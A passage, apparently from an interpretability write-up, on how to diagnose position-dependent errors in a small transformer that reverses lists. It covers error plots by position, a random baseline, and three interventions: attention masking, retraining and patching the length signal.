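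The most useful plot would show the error rate at each output position for each list length used in training, and how often the network wrongly produced a neighbour of the source item, a special token or some other item. It would also need a baseline for errors scattered at random. Two of the three outputs in a three-item list are at an end, so random errors would often look like end errors.

Counting errors by position would be easy for the reversal program that Lee and colleagues audited. They ran a sorting program on all 19,530 lists of the kind the reversal program takes, and running the reversal program on the same lists would produce 112,305 outputs. At an error rate of 0.04%, about 45 of them would be wrong. If the errors had nothing to do with position, about 16 of the 45 would be at the first or last place.

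Three interventions could then separate the causes. The first is to stop the copying head from attending to the start and end tokens. In the example with the biased end token, this would raise the weight on P from 42% to 72% and leave the inner outputs almost unchanged. It should apply only to the copying head, because an earlier head may need the end token to find the length. The second is to retrain the network with more long lists, which should reduce errors at the ends if rarely trained positions cause them. The third is to copy the length signal from a correct run on another list of the same length into the failing run. This should correct every output if the network misread the length. An error like the one in 3, 1, 3 would probably remain after all three interventions.
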